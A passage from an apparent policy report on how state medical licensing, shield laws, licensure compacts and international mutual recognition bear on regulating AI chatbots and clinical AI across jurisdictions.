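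The court then found that the law would survive even intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. New Jersey's law would meet this test mainly because the burden was slight. The plaintiffs had not claimed that the fees were prohibitive or that the paperwork added much to what their home states already required.

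The commerce claim failed for similar reasons. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts have inferred from this a limit on state laws, called the dormant Commerce Clause, which bars them from discriminating against outsiders or burdening that trade too heavily. New Jersey's law does not discriminate, because a doctor based in New Jersey needs the same licence. To win on the burden alone, the plaintiffs had to show that the burden clearly exceeded the local benefit to an excessive degree. They alleged only a few extra weeks, several hundred dollars and some administrative work. They also alleged that two years of waivers had caused no harm, but Hardiman reasoned that even if this were true, it would not make such small burdens excessive.

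The court's reasoning depends heavily on how light the burden was, so the ruling gives less support to burdensome entry rules. A specialist with evidence that 50 separate applications made a national practice unworkable might do better than MacDonald and Gardner did.

### Licensing a speaker and dictating a viewpoint

A state's power to decide who may give medical advice does not let it decide what the advice is. The Supreme Court made this distinction in *Chiles v. Salazar* in March 2026, five months before the New Jersey ruling. Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who offers only talk therapy. A 2019 state law barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but expressly allowed them to offer acceptance and support. Colorado defended the law as a protection against harmful treatment.

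The Court held, eight to one, that the law discriminated based on viewpoint when the state applied it to Chiles's conversations. It also held that the lower courts had reviewed the law too leniently, and it sent the case back to them. The ruling did not affect the ban on physical techniques, such as electric shocks, because Chiles had not challenged it.

Colorado had compared its law to ordinary medical licensing. The Court replied that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with professionals' qualifications, and that a state's interest in those qualifications does not let it dictate a professional's point of view. New Jersey can therefore make MacDonald pass a background check before discussing J.A.'s scan, but it would struggle to defend a law that let doctors argue only one side of a dispute about treatment.

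Some conduct rules restrict discussion of a subject without favouring a side. In a concurring opinion, Justice Kagan wrote that such a rule for doctors and counsellors would raise a harder question and might not need strict scrutiny. Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, argued that states have long regulated medical treatment and do not lose that power when the treatment consists of words.

Neither case involved a machine, and it is uncertain how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. If courts apply it, the AI notices required by state chatbot laws seem fairly likely to survive, because courts are usually more lenient towards laws that make businesses disclose plain, uncontroversial facts. Illinois's ban on AI therapy resembles a licensing law, since it reserves a service for qualified people. A law that let chatbots give one answer to a contested moral question but banned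 the opposite one would resemble Colorado's.

*Chiles* may also prevent some contradictions between American states. Kagan points out that a mirror-image law banning therapy that affirms a minor's identity would meet the same objection. If one state required chatbots to affirm a view and another prohibited them from affirming it, both laws would be vulnerable, and a provider might end up bound by neither. The ruling does not help with conflicts involving other countries' rules.

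### Assisted dying across a state line

States also disagree about whether some treatments should be legal at all. Since 2019, New Jersey has let doctors prescribe lethal pills to terminally ill residents with six months or less to live. Assisting a suicide is a crime in neighbouring Pennsylvania, where, as Bibas points out, a prescription that is legal in New Jersey can be evidence of a felony.

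Paul Bryman, a New Jersey doctor, wanted to prescribe the pills to patients from other states. Two such patients joined the lawsuit, Judith Govatos of Delaware and Andrea Sealy of Pennsylvania, and both died before the Third Circuit ruled in December 2025. The court upheld the limit to residents. Bryman relied mainly on the Constitution's Privileges and Immunities Clause, which guarantees visitors from other states certain basic rights. Bibas doubted that assisted dying was one of them, but held that New Jersey had good reasons for the limit in any case:

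- New Jersey can protect its doctors from liability at home, but not from prosecution in a state where assisting a suicide is a crime.
- Keeping the practice among residents avoids friction with states that prohibit it.
- New Jersey bans insurance contracts that put pressure on patients to go through with their request, but it can't police contracts made under other states' laws.

The patient-location rule does not resolve this dispute. The patient and doctor may both be in New Jersey when the doctor writes the prescription, but the patient may take the pills at home in Pennsylvania, which could then claim authority over what the doctor did. New Jersey reduces that risk by considering where patients live, which doctors must verify with documents such as driving licences and tax returns.

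Only Oregon and Vermont accept patients from other states for assisted suicide, according to Courthouse News' *New Jersey doctors can't provide assisted suicide to out-of-state patients* (2025). Both once required patients to be residents, but they settled lawsuits by agreeing not to enforce that rule, and their legislatures then repealed it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Doctors in those states can treat more patients, but they take on the legal risk that New Jersey wanted to spare its own doctors.

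### Abortion pills and shield laws

Some states protect doctors who provide abortions to patients in states that prohibit them. The Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, and 13 states now prohibit abortion throughout pregnancy. A doctor elsewhere can still see a patient in one of those states by video, prescribe abortion pills and post them. Under the patient-location rule, a New York doctor who does this for a patient in Louisiana is practising in Louisiana and breaking its law.

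*Abortion Shield Laws Face GOP Push at the Supreme Court* (Henderson, 2026) reports that eight states have shield laws for doctors in this position. Louisiana, Arkansas and Alabama oppose these laws, and their *Motion for Leave to File Bill of Complaint* gives the fullest list of what the laws do. Shield laws commonly bar extradition, which means handing a person over to another state for prosecution. They also forbid officials and private organisations to cooperate with other states' investigators, block recognition of those states' court judgments, and protect doctors from professional discipline.

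Louisiana has already run into these obstacles. It indicted a New York doctor in January 2025 over pills prescribed to a Louisiana teenager, and later tried to extradite Remy Coeytaux, a doctor in California. Both states' governors refused to hand over the doctors. California law leaves extradition decisions to the governor, so the state's protection depends partly on who holds that office (Fortiér, 2026, *Lawmakers Look To Make Abortion Shield Laws Less Dependent on Who’s Governor*).

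Henderson reports that the Guttmacher Institute, which tracks abortion data, counted 91,000 telehealth abortions in 2025 for patients in states with total bans. Of these, 9,350 were in Louisiana, or about 780 a month. The three states' complaint uses a different survey, which puts Louisiana's figure at about 1,000 a month. On either count, a state's ban has limited effect on a remote doctor if the doctor's own state won't help enforce it. The patient's location determines which rules the doctor breaks, but the state where the doctor lives and works has much of the power to punish the doctor.

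On 30 September 2026, Louisiana, Arkansas and Alabama asked the Supreme Court for permission to sue New York, Massachusetts and California directly in that court. The Constitution allows a dispute between states to start in the Supreme Court, though the Court rarely agrees to hear one. Louisiana, Arkansas and Alabama argue that the other three states' shield laws impose those states' abortion policies on the whole country. Among other claims, they say the laws violate the dormant Commerce Clause and the Full Faith and Credit Clause, which requires states to respect one another's laws and judgments.

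The defendants, California, Massachusetts and New York, replied on 30 November. Their *Brief in Opposition* (2026) argues that other courts can decide these questions and that the claims lack merit. It also objects that the challengers treat different provisions as one and have not shown that those provisions caused their injuries. California's extradition rule gives some support to the objection about treating provisions as one, because it leaves the governor a choice, while the complaint describes shield laws as commonly barring extradition.

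Eighteen Republican attorneys general and 52 Republican members of Congress then filed briefs urging the Court to take the case. As of 3 December, the Court had not said whether it would, and doctors were still posting pills. Two other cases could change the legal position sooner. The three states sued 30 out-of-state providers in a federal court in Louisiana on the day they went to the Supreme Court. Louisiana is also challenging the federal rules that allow the pills to be posted, though Law360's *5th Circ. Appears Skeptical Of La. Abortion Pill Suit* reports that appeals judges questioned the state's right to bring that case. If federal law stopped doctors from posting the pills, state shield laws could not override it.

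The doctor can comply with both states' laws by declining the patient. But if a Louisiana court ordered a company to hand over the doctor's records and a shield law forbade it to cooperate, the company could not obey both. An AI provider could face the same problem with a stored conversation about abortion pills.

### What carries over to AI

These medical laws use three different facts to decide which state's rules apply.

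| Deciding fact | Medical example | Consequence for an AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| Where the patient is at the time | New Jersey's telemedicine law | The rules change when a user crosses a border |
| Where the patient lives | New Jersey's assisted dying law | Travellers keep their home state's rules, but the provider has to check where users live |
| Where the professional is | Shield laws | One state's rules cover every user, and other states lose much of their control over what their residents receive |

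The user's location seems the most likely basis for AI rules, because states already apply the rules of the patient's location to remote doctors, and legislators want to protect people inside their borders. California's duty to alert parents would then apply to the Utah teenager during a holiday there. A doctor can ask where the patient is, but an AI provider usually has only an estimate of the user's location. As with assisted dying, a location rule may not stop the user's home state from claiming authority, especially if the user acts on the advice after returning.

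The court's reasoning about burdens applies even more strongly to AI companies when the rule is an entry rule. If all 50 states charged $550, each doctor would pay $27,500 to practise nationwide. If states licensed AI systems at the same price, a company could pay $27,500 once and serve millions of people.

Conduct rules could be far more expensive. If one state's rule forced a provider to change its model for everyone, the rule would affect conversations that had no connection to that state. Hardiman noted that the two doctors had alleged no such nationwide effect, and contrasted their case with opinions on laws that reached further, including one in *National Pork Producers v. Ross*, a dispute over California's pork rules. An AI company could still argue that a state's conduct rule has a nationwide effect.

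It also matters whether a chatbot gives general information or advises an individual. Hardiman wrote that people without a licence may join national conversations about medicine but may not give diagnoses or medical advice to individual patients. A web page on the causes of headaches is general information, but a chatbot can start with the same information and move towards diagnosis within a few messages. The opinion quotes Benjamin Rush, a doctor and a founder of the United States, who told other doctors to ask patients how long they had been ill, how the illness began and what they ate. A chatbot that asks these questions and then names migraine as the likely cause is doing much of what early licensing laws reserved for doctors.

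Courts have applied licensing laws to people who only talked. In 1943, a New Jersey court found that the owner of a food shop had practised medicine without a licence by diagnosing people's ailments and giving an opinion on the causes. New Jersey's definition of medical practice covers diagnosis "by any means or methods", which could include software, although the state's licensing exams and background checks are designed for human applicants.

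Other states use different tests for who needs a licence. In *Brokamp v. James* (2023), the Second Circuit, whose territory includes New York, held that the state's licensing law for mental health counsellors was neutral about content because the need for a licence depended on the purpose and context of the conversation, regardless of its topic. A test of purpose would more readily cover a chatbot sold as a therapist than a general assistant that happens to comfort a user. New Jersey's definition could also cover a general assistant that offered a diagnosis.

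The Third Circuit left two questions open that matter for AI. It did not decide whether medical licensing laws must pass intermediate scrutiny or only rational-basis review, the most lenient test, because New Jersey's law passed the stricter test. The choice of test could decide a challenge to a more burdensome law. The court also declined to say what other speech a state may reserve for licence holders, since both sides agreed that what MacDonald and Gardner wanted to say was medical practice. An AI provider would probably dispute that its chatbot's replies are medical practice.

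## What have medical licensure compacts achieved, and could AI systems use one?

A specialist such as MacDonald who wants to advise patients in ten states needs ten licences. Licensure compacts make those licences easier to get. They are agreements between states whose legislatures each enact the same text as law. *Trends in US State and Territory Participation in Interstate Healthcare Licensure Compacts* (2025) counted 15 compacts for health professions in April 2024 and 291 state bills enacting them. If states start to license AI systems that give medical advice, their providers will probably want a similar compact.

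### How a doctor gets licences through the compact

The Interstate Medical Licensure Compact has processed applications since April 2017. IMLCC's *The Expedited Pathway To Medical Licensure* (2026), which the compact's commission presented in slightly different versions to California's two medical boards, describes these steps:

1. The doctor names a home state, where they already hold a full licence. They must also live there, do at least a quarter of their work there, have an employer there or pay federal income tax as a resident there.
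2. The home state checks the doctor against nine standards. These cover medical school, residency, specialty certification and exam attempts. They exclude anyone with a criminal record, past discipline, an open investigation or a problem with the federal drug agency, and the doctor must pass an FBI background check.
3. If the doctor qualifies, the home state issues a letter of qualification. The application costs $700, of which the commission keeps $400 and the home state $300.
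4. The doctor chooses other member states and pays each one's licence fee. Each of those states then issues its own full licence.
5. Member states share disciplinary data. When one state reports an action against a doctor, the commission notifies the others within 48 hours.

The letter binds the states that receive it. IMLCC told the Medical Board of California that a member state must issue a licence to any doctor with a valid letter, even if the state had previously refused that doctor's ordinary application. The receiving state can't add entry requirements or repeat the home state's checks of fixed facts, such as a medical degree. It has some protection because every member has enacted the same standards, and a federal court can find a state in default if it ignores them.

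If the home state suspends or revokes a doctor's licence, every other member state must do the same. If a different member suspends the doctor, the others can each decide how to respond, but the doctor can no longer use the compact. States do not have to share complaints that are still confidential unless they are taking part in a joint investigation.

The Nurse Licensure Compact goes further by letting a registered nurse with a multistate licence from one member state practise in all the others without a letter, a new application or another fee. Deyo, Ghosh and Plemmons, in *Access to Care and Physician-Practice Growth after the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact*, call this model "mutual recognition" and the doctors' model "expedited licensure".

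### Speed, membership and discipline

IMLCC (2025) studied 8,449 applications that doctors completed between April 2024 and March 2025. Applicants obtained 4.0 licences on average. The 14% who obtained seven or more raised this average, while 62% wanted only one or two. Applicants waited an average of 37 days for the letter and 20 more for the licences. About 7% were ineligible.

The next year's averages were 38 days and 22 days. CompHealth, a staffing firm, says the 22-day figure covers applications completed between April 2025 and March 2026. The letter had taken 52 days in the study published in 2022, so the process became faster and then levelled off.

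The compact may save little time for a doctor who wants a licence in just one more state. *State Medical Licenses Without Borders* (Parker, 2026) cites American Medical Association advice to allow at least two months for an ordinary licence, and the compact also takes about two months from start to finish. The saving grows with the number of states because the home state checks the doctor only once. *From the President* (Rao-Patel, 2026) reports that North Carolina's medical board issued compact licences in an average of nine days in early 2026. The board had previously told applicants to allow up to 120 days. This comparison somewhat overstates the time saved, since 120 days was an upper limit and the nine days probably leave out the home state's check.

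By August 2026, the compact had 46 members: 44 states, the District of Columbia and Guam. Four were still preparing to take part, and two only issued licences. Members had issued more than 220,000 licences through the compact, and 65,558 doctors had used it. IMLCC's *FY2025 Annual Report* gives the compact's share of new licences in member states as 30% in one place and 37% in another, so the counts are safer to rely on than the percentages.

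According to the commission, California, Massachusetts, New York, Oregon, South Carolina and Virginia are not in the compact, but Stainton reports that Massachusetts is. If the commission is right, Gardner could have used the compact from Pittsburgh, but MacDonald probably could not have used it from Boston.

The commission has never studied the compact's effect on patient safety. It reports that states had disciplined 175 of the 65,558 doctors by the end of July 2026, or about 0.3%. This is weak evidence that the compact is safe, because only doctors with clean records can use it and the commission gives no figure for similar doctors outside it. The home states' checks seem fairly reliable. By the end of June, the home states and others had found 87 of 132,693 letters invalid, mostly because the doctor lacked a specialty certificate, had taken an exam too many times or had trained in an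 unaccredited residency. But the home states found most of these errors themselves, and nobody seems to have audited the letters independently.

### Whether easier entry helped patients

Deyo and colleagues used Medicare records from 2014 to 2020 to study the compact's effect. They followed 145,012 people who were probably physicians and had a single practice location in 2014. Because states joined the compact in different years, the researchers could use a method called staggered difference-in-differences. They compared how doctors' practices changed after their state joined with how practices changed over the same period in states that had not joined. They report about 3% more out-of-state practices among doctors from member states.

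The size of the effect is uncertain. The paper's abstract gives the 3% as the increase in out-of-state practices, but its results section gives 3.15% as the increase in all practices, including those in the doctor's own state. The out-of-state increase in that section is 0.03 to 0.05 practices per doctor, or roughly one new practice for every 20 to 33 doctors. Deyo and colleagues advise readers to rely only on the direction and statistical significance of their results, because their sample is a small part of the profession.

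Other details suggest a modest effect. Only 2% to 3% of the doctors practised in more than one state, and states that joined in 2019 or 2020 saw no significant growth. Doctors in the interior of a state expanded more than those near a border, perhaps because many doctors near a border already had a second licence. The data record practice addresses, so they could miss a doctor who sees patients in another state only by video.

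The IMLCC cites this research to argue that the compact is twice as effective as any other action at bringing physicians to a state. Deyo and colleagues made a narrower comparison and found that practices grew almost twice as much in participating states as in other states.

The evidence for nurses is thinner. Norris and Nandy's preliminary analysis, *The Nurse Licensure Compact's Effect on Telemedicine Usage* (Knee Regulatory Research Center, 2023), used insurance claims from 2019 to compare states inside and outside the nurses' compact. Patients in member states used out-of-state providers for a slightly larger share of telemedicine, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because the study covers only one year, before the pandemic made remote care common, it can't rule out a small effect or a later one. A nurse's licence may also make little difference to a remote visit if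 the doctor in charge isn't licensed in the patient's state.

Some states recognise out-of-state licences without a compact, through a policy called universal licence recognition. Such a state accepts professionals licensed in any other state if their qualifications are similar enough. The other states don't need to agree or accept its professionals in return.

Oh and Kleiner (2025), in *Does Universal Occupational Licensing Recognition Improve Patient Access?*, tested whether universal licensing recognition adds anything to the doctors' compact. They compared three states that later extended universal recognition to physicians (Idaho, Montana and South Dakota) with eight that did not. All 11 had joined the compact in 2015. In a national telephone survey of adults aged 25 to 64 from 2018 to 2023, more people in the three states came to have a personal doctor and fewer went without care because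 of cost. Routine check-ups did not change significantly.

More doctors in the three states worked in at least two states, including some who also practised in a state outside the compact, but doctors did not move to the three states in greater numbers. Oh and Kleiner then looked at states that had joined the compact in 2016. Three of the four that adopted universal recognition for physicians required them to become residents, and they found no clear benefit there. This fits their explanation that patients gained from doctors who worked across state borders without moving.

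The result is encouraging, but it comes from three thinly populated states, and part of it depends on the method. When Oh and Kleiner split the sample by age, the differences in cost problems among older adults were already significant before the reform. Using one of their alternative statistical methods, they found no significant effect on cost problems.

All these studies may understate what easier entry would do for AI. A doctor with four licences still has the same number of working hours, so time for patients in a new state must be taken from other work. An AI system could start serving every patient in a new state on the day it got a licence, and any dangerous flaw in it would reach them just as quickly.

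### One licence does not mean one set of rules

Compacts make it easier for doctors to get licensed in other states, but each state's conduct rules still apply. IMLCC told California's board that the state's own medical practice act would apply to every California licence, however the doctor obtained it. A doctor with licences in four states has to meet the prescribing and continuing education requirements of all four. In the notation of permitted sets, a compact lets the doctor into jurisdiction j but does not change P_j(x).

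This division lets states with opposite abortion laws belong to the same compact, whose text adopts the patient-location rule. States with shield laws are still wary of the compact. California, Massachusetts and New York, which Louisiana wants to sue over their shield laws, are outside it. The commission lists concern about such laws among the most common reasons states don't join.

The commission replies that no member states have opened a joint investigation into abortion or gender-affirming care, and that no doctor has faced discipline for actions that another state's practice act governs. But the suspension rule gives states with shield laws some reason for caution. If a doctor's home state suspended them for performing an abortion, every other member state would have to suspend them too, even where the abortion would have been legal.

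The difference between entry and conduct matters even more for chatbots. The companion chatbot laws of Washington, Oregon and Connecticut consist almost entirely of conduct rules. None of these states requires a licence to offer a companion chatbot, so a licensure compact would not help companies comply with their laws. A compact would become useful only if states began to require licences, as they might for AI systems that diagnose or treat patients.

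### Parker's federal alternative

Parker, a law professor at the University of Georgia, argues that the doctors' compact has failed to remove the barrier to practising across state lines. Six states have not joined, and any member can leave by repealing its law, though none has yet. Doctors still have to pay for a separate licence in each state. Texas charges $833.25 for a compact licence and Alabama $75, and both charge for renewals.

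Parker wants Congress to make a medical licence work like a driver's licence. A driver from Georgia can use a Georgia licence in Florida but must obey Florida's speed limits. Under the proposed State Medical Licensing Reciprocity Act, every state would have to accept a licence from the state where the doctor is domiciled. States would keep their own rules on how to practise medicine and would have to honour any suspension or revocation by the doctor's home state.

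The legal argument relies on the Full Faith and Credit Clause, which requires states to respect each other's laws and court judgments and lets Congress define their effect in other states. Parker reasons that the clause covers a medical licence because the licence is an extension of the state law behind it. Without an act of Congress, states would have to respect a doctor's licence but not its revocation, because medical boards are not courts and their decisions are not final judgments. Parker's Act would stop doctors who lose their licence at home from continuing to practise elsewhere.

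Congress has already allowed some doctors to work across state lines. Those who work for the Department of Veterans Affairs or the armed forces can treat patients in any state, and a 2018 law helps doctors who travel with sports teams. These laws cover narrow groups, and Congress did not pass them under the Full Faith and Credit Clause. Parker acknowledges that the Supreme Court has never defined how far Congress's power under the clause extends. The Act might also conflict with the limits on Congress's power to command state officials, an issue Parker leaves for later work.

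| Arrangement | Who checks the professional's qualifications | What the professional needs to practise in another state |
|---|---|---|
| Interstate Medical Licensure Compact | The home state, for all members | A letter of qualification and a separate licence |
| Nurse Licensure Compact | The home state, for all members | Nothing more, if the other state is a member |
| Universal licence recognition | The original state, subject to the new state's test of similarity | Recognition by the new state, and sometimes residence there |
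| Parker's proposed Act | The state where the doctor is domiciled | Nothing more |

Under all four arrangements, the professional still has to follow the conduct rules of the state where they treat the patient.

### Proposals to license clinical AI

In a November 2025 article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra proposed licensing generative AI. *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, published by Bressman's research institute, Penn LDI, summarises the proposal. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical software as a device, which suits a tool from a single manufacturer that does one job, such as flagging high-risk spots on a lung scan. But a generative system may answer almost any medical question. One company may build the model, another adapt it and a third add plug-ins, with no clear rule about who is responsible for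 the result.

Bressman and colleagues would treat such a system more like a newly qualified clinician. It would take "board examinations" in specific skills, then work in a kind of supervised residency at an approved health centre. Its licence would list what it may do, for which patients and with how much independence. It would take updated tests every year. A board could demand changes to the software, suspend the licence or revoke it, and would publish a list of the models it had disciplined. The supervising clinician and institution would be liable for mistakes made by a system with a restricted licence, and developers would become liable as their systems gained independence.

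The proposal would mostly avoid the need for a compact. Ideally, a new federal board would run the scheme and the FDA could keep assessing products before release, so developers would not have to apply to 50 states. State medical boards could handle later oversight and discipline, with a federal body to keep their standards consistent. Otherwise, a company might get a single national approval and then face 50 different disciplinary systems.

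Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a model bill that any state could pass without waiting for Congress. The institute, which presents the bill as "pro-innovation", wants states to license the company that operates a clinical AI service as a new type of healthcare provider. Whether the company needs a licence depends on how independently the system acts and how serious the patient's condition is:

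- A system that only gives information never needs one.
- A system that suggests diagnoses or treatments, and leaves the decision to the user or a clinician, needs one only if the condition is critical or urgent and people rely on the system in place of a clinician's judgment.
- A system that diagnoses or treats under human supervision usually needs one.
- A system that does so without supervision always needs one.

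A chatbot that asks about someone's headaches and suggests migraine would probably be exempt, even though New Jersey's definition of medical practice might cover it. Such differences would make it hard for two states to recognise each other's AI licences before they agree on what requires a licence.

New licence holders would normally spend at least two years in a supervised trial, during which the regulator could limit their patients, locations and tasks. To get a full licence, a company would have to show that its system performed at least as well as humans. The bill would also protect companies from slow or restrictive regulators. If the regulator missed its deadline, usually 90 days from a complete application, the company would automatically get a temporary licence after swearing that it met the minimum requirements. A rule that materially restricted what these systems may do would need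 the support of two-thirds of an advisory board.

The bill has its own version of universal licence recognition. A state that passed it would have to license an AI service that held an unrestricted authorisation from another state, unless the other state's safeguards were materially weaker, the company was in trouble with its regulator or the company wanted to do more than the first state allowed. The service could skip the two-year trial. A separate clause lets companies in one state's trial enter another state's trial if the second state considers the two similar. A temporary licence that the first regulator never properly assessed might therefore help a company enter a second state.

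Another gap is that the records the bill requires might not cover the underlying model. Companies would have to keep a record of every version of their system for two years, so that investigators could reconstruct how it handled a patient. But the bill exempts components the company can't access, and gives general-purpose language models as an example. If most of a chatbot's reply came from another company's model, the record might leave out the part that went wrong.

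### What a compact for AI would need

States could use the structure of the doctors' compact for clinical AI, though several parts would need a different design. One state would review a system, the others would accept that state's findings, and all would share data on problems.

A compact for medical AI would first need common standards. Doctors already took national exams and trained in accredited programmes before their compact existed, so its drafters could refer to requirements that most states shared. Medical AI has no equivalent national exam, so members would have to agree on tests, for example of whether a system recognises an emergency, stays within its approved tasks and responds safely to a suicidal patient.

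They would also have to decide what the licence covers. A doctor remains the same person after moving to a new hospital, but a provider can change a chatbot's behaviour overnight. A licence could cover a specific combination of model, system prompt, filters and settings for certain tasks. The compact could require notice of small changes and new tests for large ones, such as a switch to a new model.

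Choosing the home reviewer would be harder than choosing a doctor's home state. Parker relies on the domicile requirement to stop doctors from seeking the most lenient state, because few people would move house for an easier licence. But a company could set up an office or subsidiary in that state. The compact's commission could prevent this by assigning reviewers itself and using only states with enough technical staff.

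The doctors' compact requires members to report discipline but lets them withhold pending complaints. Members of an AI compact would need to report serious incidents before anyone had decided who was at fault, because every copy of a model has the same flaws. Each report should name the underlying model as well as the provider. If a hospital's chatbot gave a child a dangerous dose, every other provider using the same model would need to know.

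A suspension that applied in all member states would be more useful for AI than for doctors, and riskier. It could stop a dangerous fault in every member state within hours. But it would let one state's regulator, perhaps because of a political dispute, shut down a service that millions of people in other states relied on. The compact could let the home reviewer suspend a single function, such as prescribing, and require a vote of the other members to extend the suspension beyond a few days. Providers would need a plan for patients in the middle of treatment, which the Cicero Institute's bill already requires.

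Finally, the compact would have to be easy to update. *Trends in US State and Territory Participation in Interstate Healthcare Licensure Compacts* found that the time from first discussions to a finished model law ranged from 1 to 20 years. The drafters of the nurses' compact finished a revised version in 2015, but all 25 members had to pass new legislation or amendments, and the revision took effect only in 2018. Developers could release and replace several generations of AI models in that time. The doctors' commission can make rules by majority vote, and an AI compact could let its commission set technical tests the same way, though states would then have to accept some tests they had voted against.

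### What it could not settle

Even a well-designed compact would leave most conflicts between state chatbot laws unresolved. A provider licensed in both California and Utah would still not know whether to alert a Utah teenager's parents while the teenager is on holiday in California. A compact would also leave open whether Oregon's "additional intervention" for a suicidal 15-year-old counts as a mental health service in Connecticut. Licensed providers might still face lawsuits too, since Oregon lets injured users sue over breaches of its companion law and a compact like the doctors' would leave that right in place.

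Bans on particular AI uses would make it hard for some states to join a similar compact. The doctors' compact requires every member to issue a licence to anyone with a valid letter. Illinois prohibits AI therapy, so it could not accept that duty for a therapy chatbot without changing its law. It could join a compact that covered only other services, such as reading scans, or one that let members exclude certain uses, though each exclusion would make the licence less useful to providers.

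Members could try to solve these problems by adding common conduct rules to the compact. That would make the compact a form of harmonisation, and Illinois and Utah would have to agree on whether a chatbot may treat depression at all.

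## When does mutual recognition between countries work?

Countries that can't agree on common rules can still accept some of each other's decisions. A country can accept another's rules, so that a product legal there is also legal at home, even if it doesn't meet local rules. It can accept another's licences, so that people qualified there need not qualify again. Or it can accept the results of another's tests and inspections. This only avoids repeating them, because the product must still meet the rules of the country where it is sold.

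Accepting another country's rules is the rarest form of mutual recognition. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016) found more than 130 agreements to accept test results, but only two arrangements in which countries accept each other's rules for goods: the EU's internal market and the one between Australia and New Zealand. The study was written for the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries.

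### Rules: a French liqueur in Germany

In 1976, a German importer called Rewe wanted to sell Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur containing 15% to 20% alcohol. German law required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25%, so Rewe could import the drink but not sell it. Rewe sued, and a German court asked Europe's highest court whether the minimum broke the treaty that guarantees free trade between member states.

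In *Rewe-Zentral AG v Bundesmonopolverwaltung für Branntwein* (1979), the Court of Justice of the European Communities held that Germany's minimum alcohol content for some drinks unlawfully restricted imports. Germany argued that weak drinks build up a tolerance for alcohol more easily than strong ones. The judges replied that German shops already sold many weak drinks, and that people usually diluted much of the strong alcohol they bought. Germany also argued that weaker drinks had an unfair price advantage, because heavy taxes make alcohol the most expensive ingredient. The judges thought a label giving the drink's origin and strength would protect buyers well enough. They saw no valid reason to keep a drink lawfully made and sold in one member state out of another.

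The judgment still lets a member state enforce its own rule against imports if the rule is necessary for purposes such as public health, consumer protection, fair trading or tax supervision. The treaty separately allows restrictions on grounds of public morality. The effect of these exceptions therefore depends largely on who decides what is necessary. In the EU, a court with authority over every member state decides, but most other groups of countries have no such court.

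Germany's broader objection was that the most lenient country's rules would end up governing everyone, so that "a single Member State could enact legislation for the whole Community". The worry is reasonable, because a German distiller held to 25% would soon ask for the same freedom as its French competitors. The EU has since dealt with part of the problem by agreeing on basic safety aims for products such as toys and machinery, while leaving manufacturers some choice in how to meet them. Pelkmans concludes in *Mutual Recognition in Goods and Services* that mutual recognition alone has contributed only modestly to the free movement of goods in the EU.

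### Goods and licences: Australia and New Zealand

Under the Trans-Tasman Mutual Recognition Arrangement, shops in Australia may sell anything that shops in New Zealand may legally sell, and vice versa, whatever the local product standards. People in registered occupations can use a registration in one country to get one in the other. The EU's court checks whether a member state has a good reason to insist on its own rule, whereas Australia and New Zealand assume that their laws have equivalent aims unless a product or a law is on a list of exceptions.

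According to Correia de Brito and colleagues, that list has 11 permanent exemptions, including certain risky foods, agricultural chemicals and gaming machines. In 2010, the governments made five special exemptions permanent, including those for medicines and road vehicles. Customs, tax and intellectual property laws are also outside the arrangement. A government can exempt a product temporarily. Ministers then decide whether to adopt a common standard, and a two-thirds majority binds every government. Australian states often banned consumer products without starting this process, which made the bans unenforceable, and Australia eventually moved to national bans.

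The arrangement also excludes doctors. They can still move between the two countries fairly easily, because one accreditation system covers medical schools in both and each country's regulator registers the other's graduates. The two countries therefore rely on shared training standards for doctors instead of accepting any licence the other issues.

For other occupations, recognition covers entry rules but not conduct rules, as under the US licensure compacts. *Mutual recognition schemes* (2015), a review by the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's economic advisory body, found that the arrangement and a similar one between the Australian states were "generally working well", but that their benefits were slowly eroding. Regulators did not always apply recognition as the law required, the list of exemptions had grown, and the group of officials meant to oversee the schemes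 was virtually defunct.

The review also considered complaints about "shopping and hopping", in which a person registers where the requirements are easiest and then uses recognition to work somewhere stricter. It proposed that governments refer disputed requirements to ministers. It also proposed letting registration bodies run their own background checks on people arriving from elsewhere, in occupations that routinely require such checks. For road vehicles, it proposed that Australia first align its design rules with United Nations standards and then remove the exemption.

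Few other countries could easily copy the arrangement. Australia and New Zealand have similar incomes, legal traditions and regulators, and signed their first preferential trade agreement in 1922. New Zealand also took part in the council through which Australian governments coordinated policy. Yet Correia de Brito and colleagues point out that the United States and Canada had many of the same advantages and didn't attempt mutual recognition in their trade agreements. They attribute much of the difference to politics. Australia's economy had fallen behind after decades of protectionism, and its governments wanted reforms that would raise productivity.

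### Test results: the European Union and the United States

The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition between the European Community and the United States* (1998) allowed a German laboratory, for example, to test a telephone against American requirements and have the American regulator accept the result. It states that neither side has to accept the other's standards. Each side keeps the power to decide how much protection its people need, and to recall or ban a product it finds dangerous.

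The agreement covered six sectors, but by 2016 it worked in only two: telecommunications equipment and electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another). Those two accounted for about a fifth of the trade that the negotiators had expected to cover. NIST, the US standards institute, still supports both. Mutual recognition suited these sectors because devices have to work together wherever they are made, and delays are expensive for companies whose supply chains cross several borders. The part on recreational boats has not operated since 2006.

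Mutual recognition failed for electrical safety because the EU and the US disagreed over who should inspect the testing laboratories. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, approves independent laboratories to test equipment, and its staff visit each one every year. The EU-US agreement expected OSHA to rely on European authorities' inspections of laboratories in Europe. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations* (2003) says that OSHA would not do so, and it suspended the EU's side of the electrical annex in response.

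The European Commission later asked OSHA to accept a manufacturer's own declaration that a product is safe, which is enough for many electrical products in the EU. OSHA refused in *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010). US law required a high degree of protection for workers, and OSHA had received no valid statistics showing that self-declaration would provide it. Self-declaration also depends on authorities finding and removing unsafe products after sale, and OSHA believed it lacked the powers and money for much of that work. It said it was not calling the European system deficient. The dispute suggests that two countries can both be satisfied with the safety of their products and still be unable to rely on each other, because their laws put the main check at different stages.

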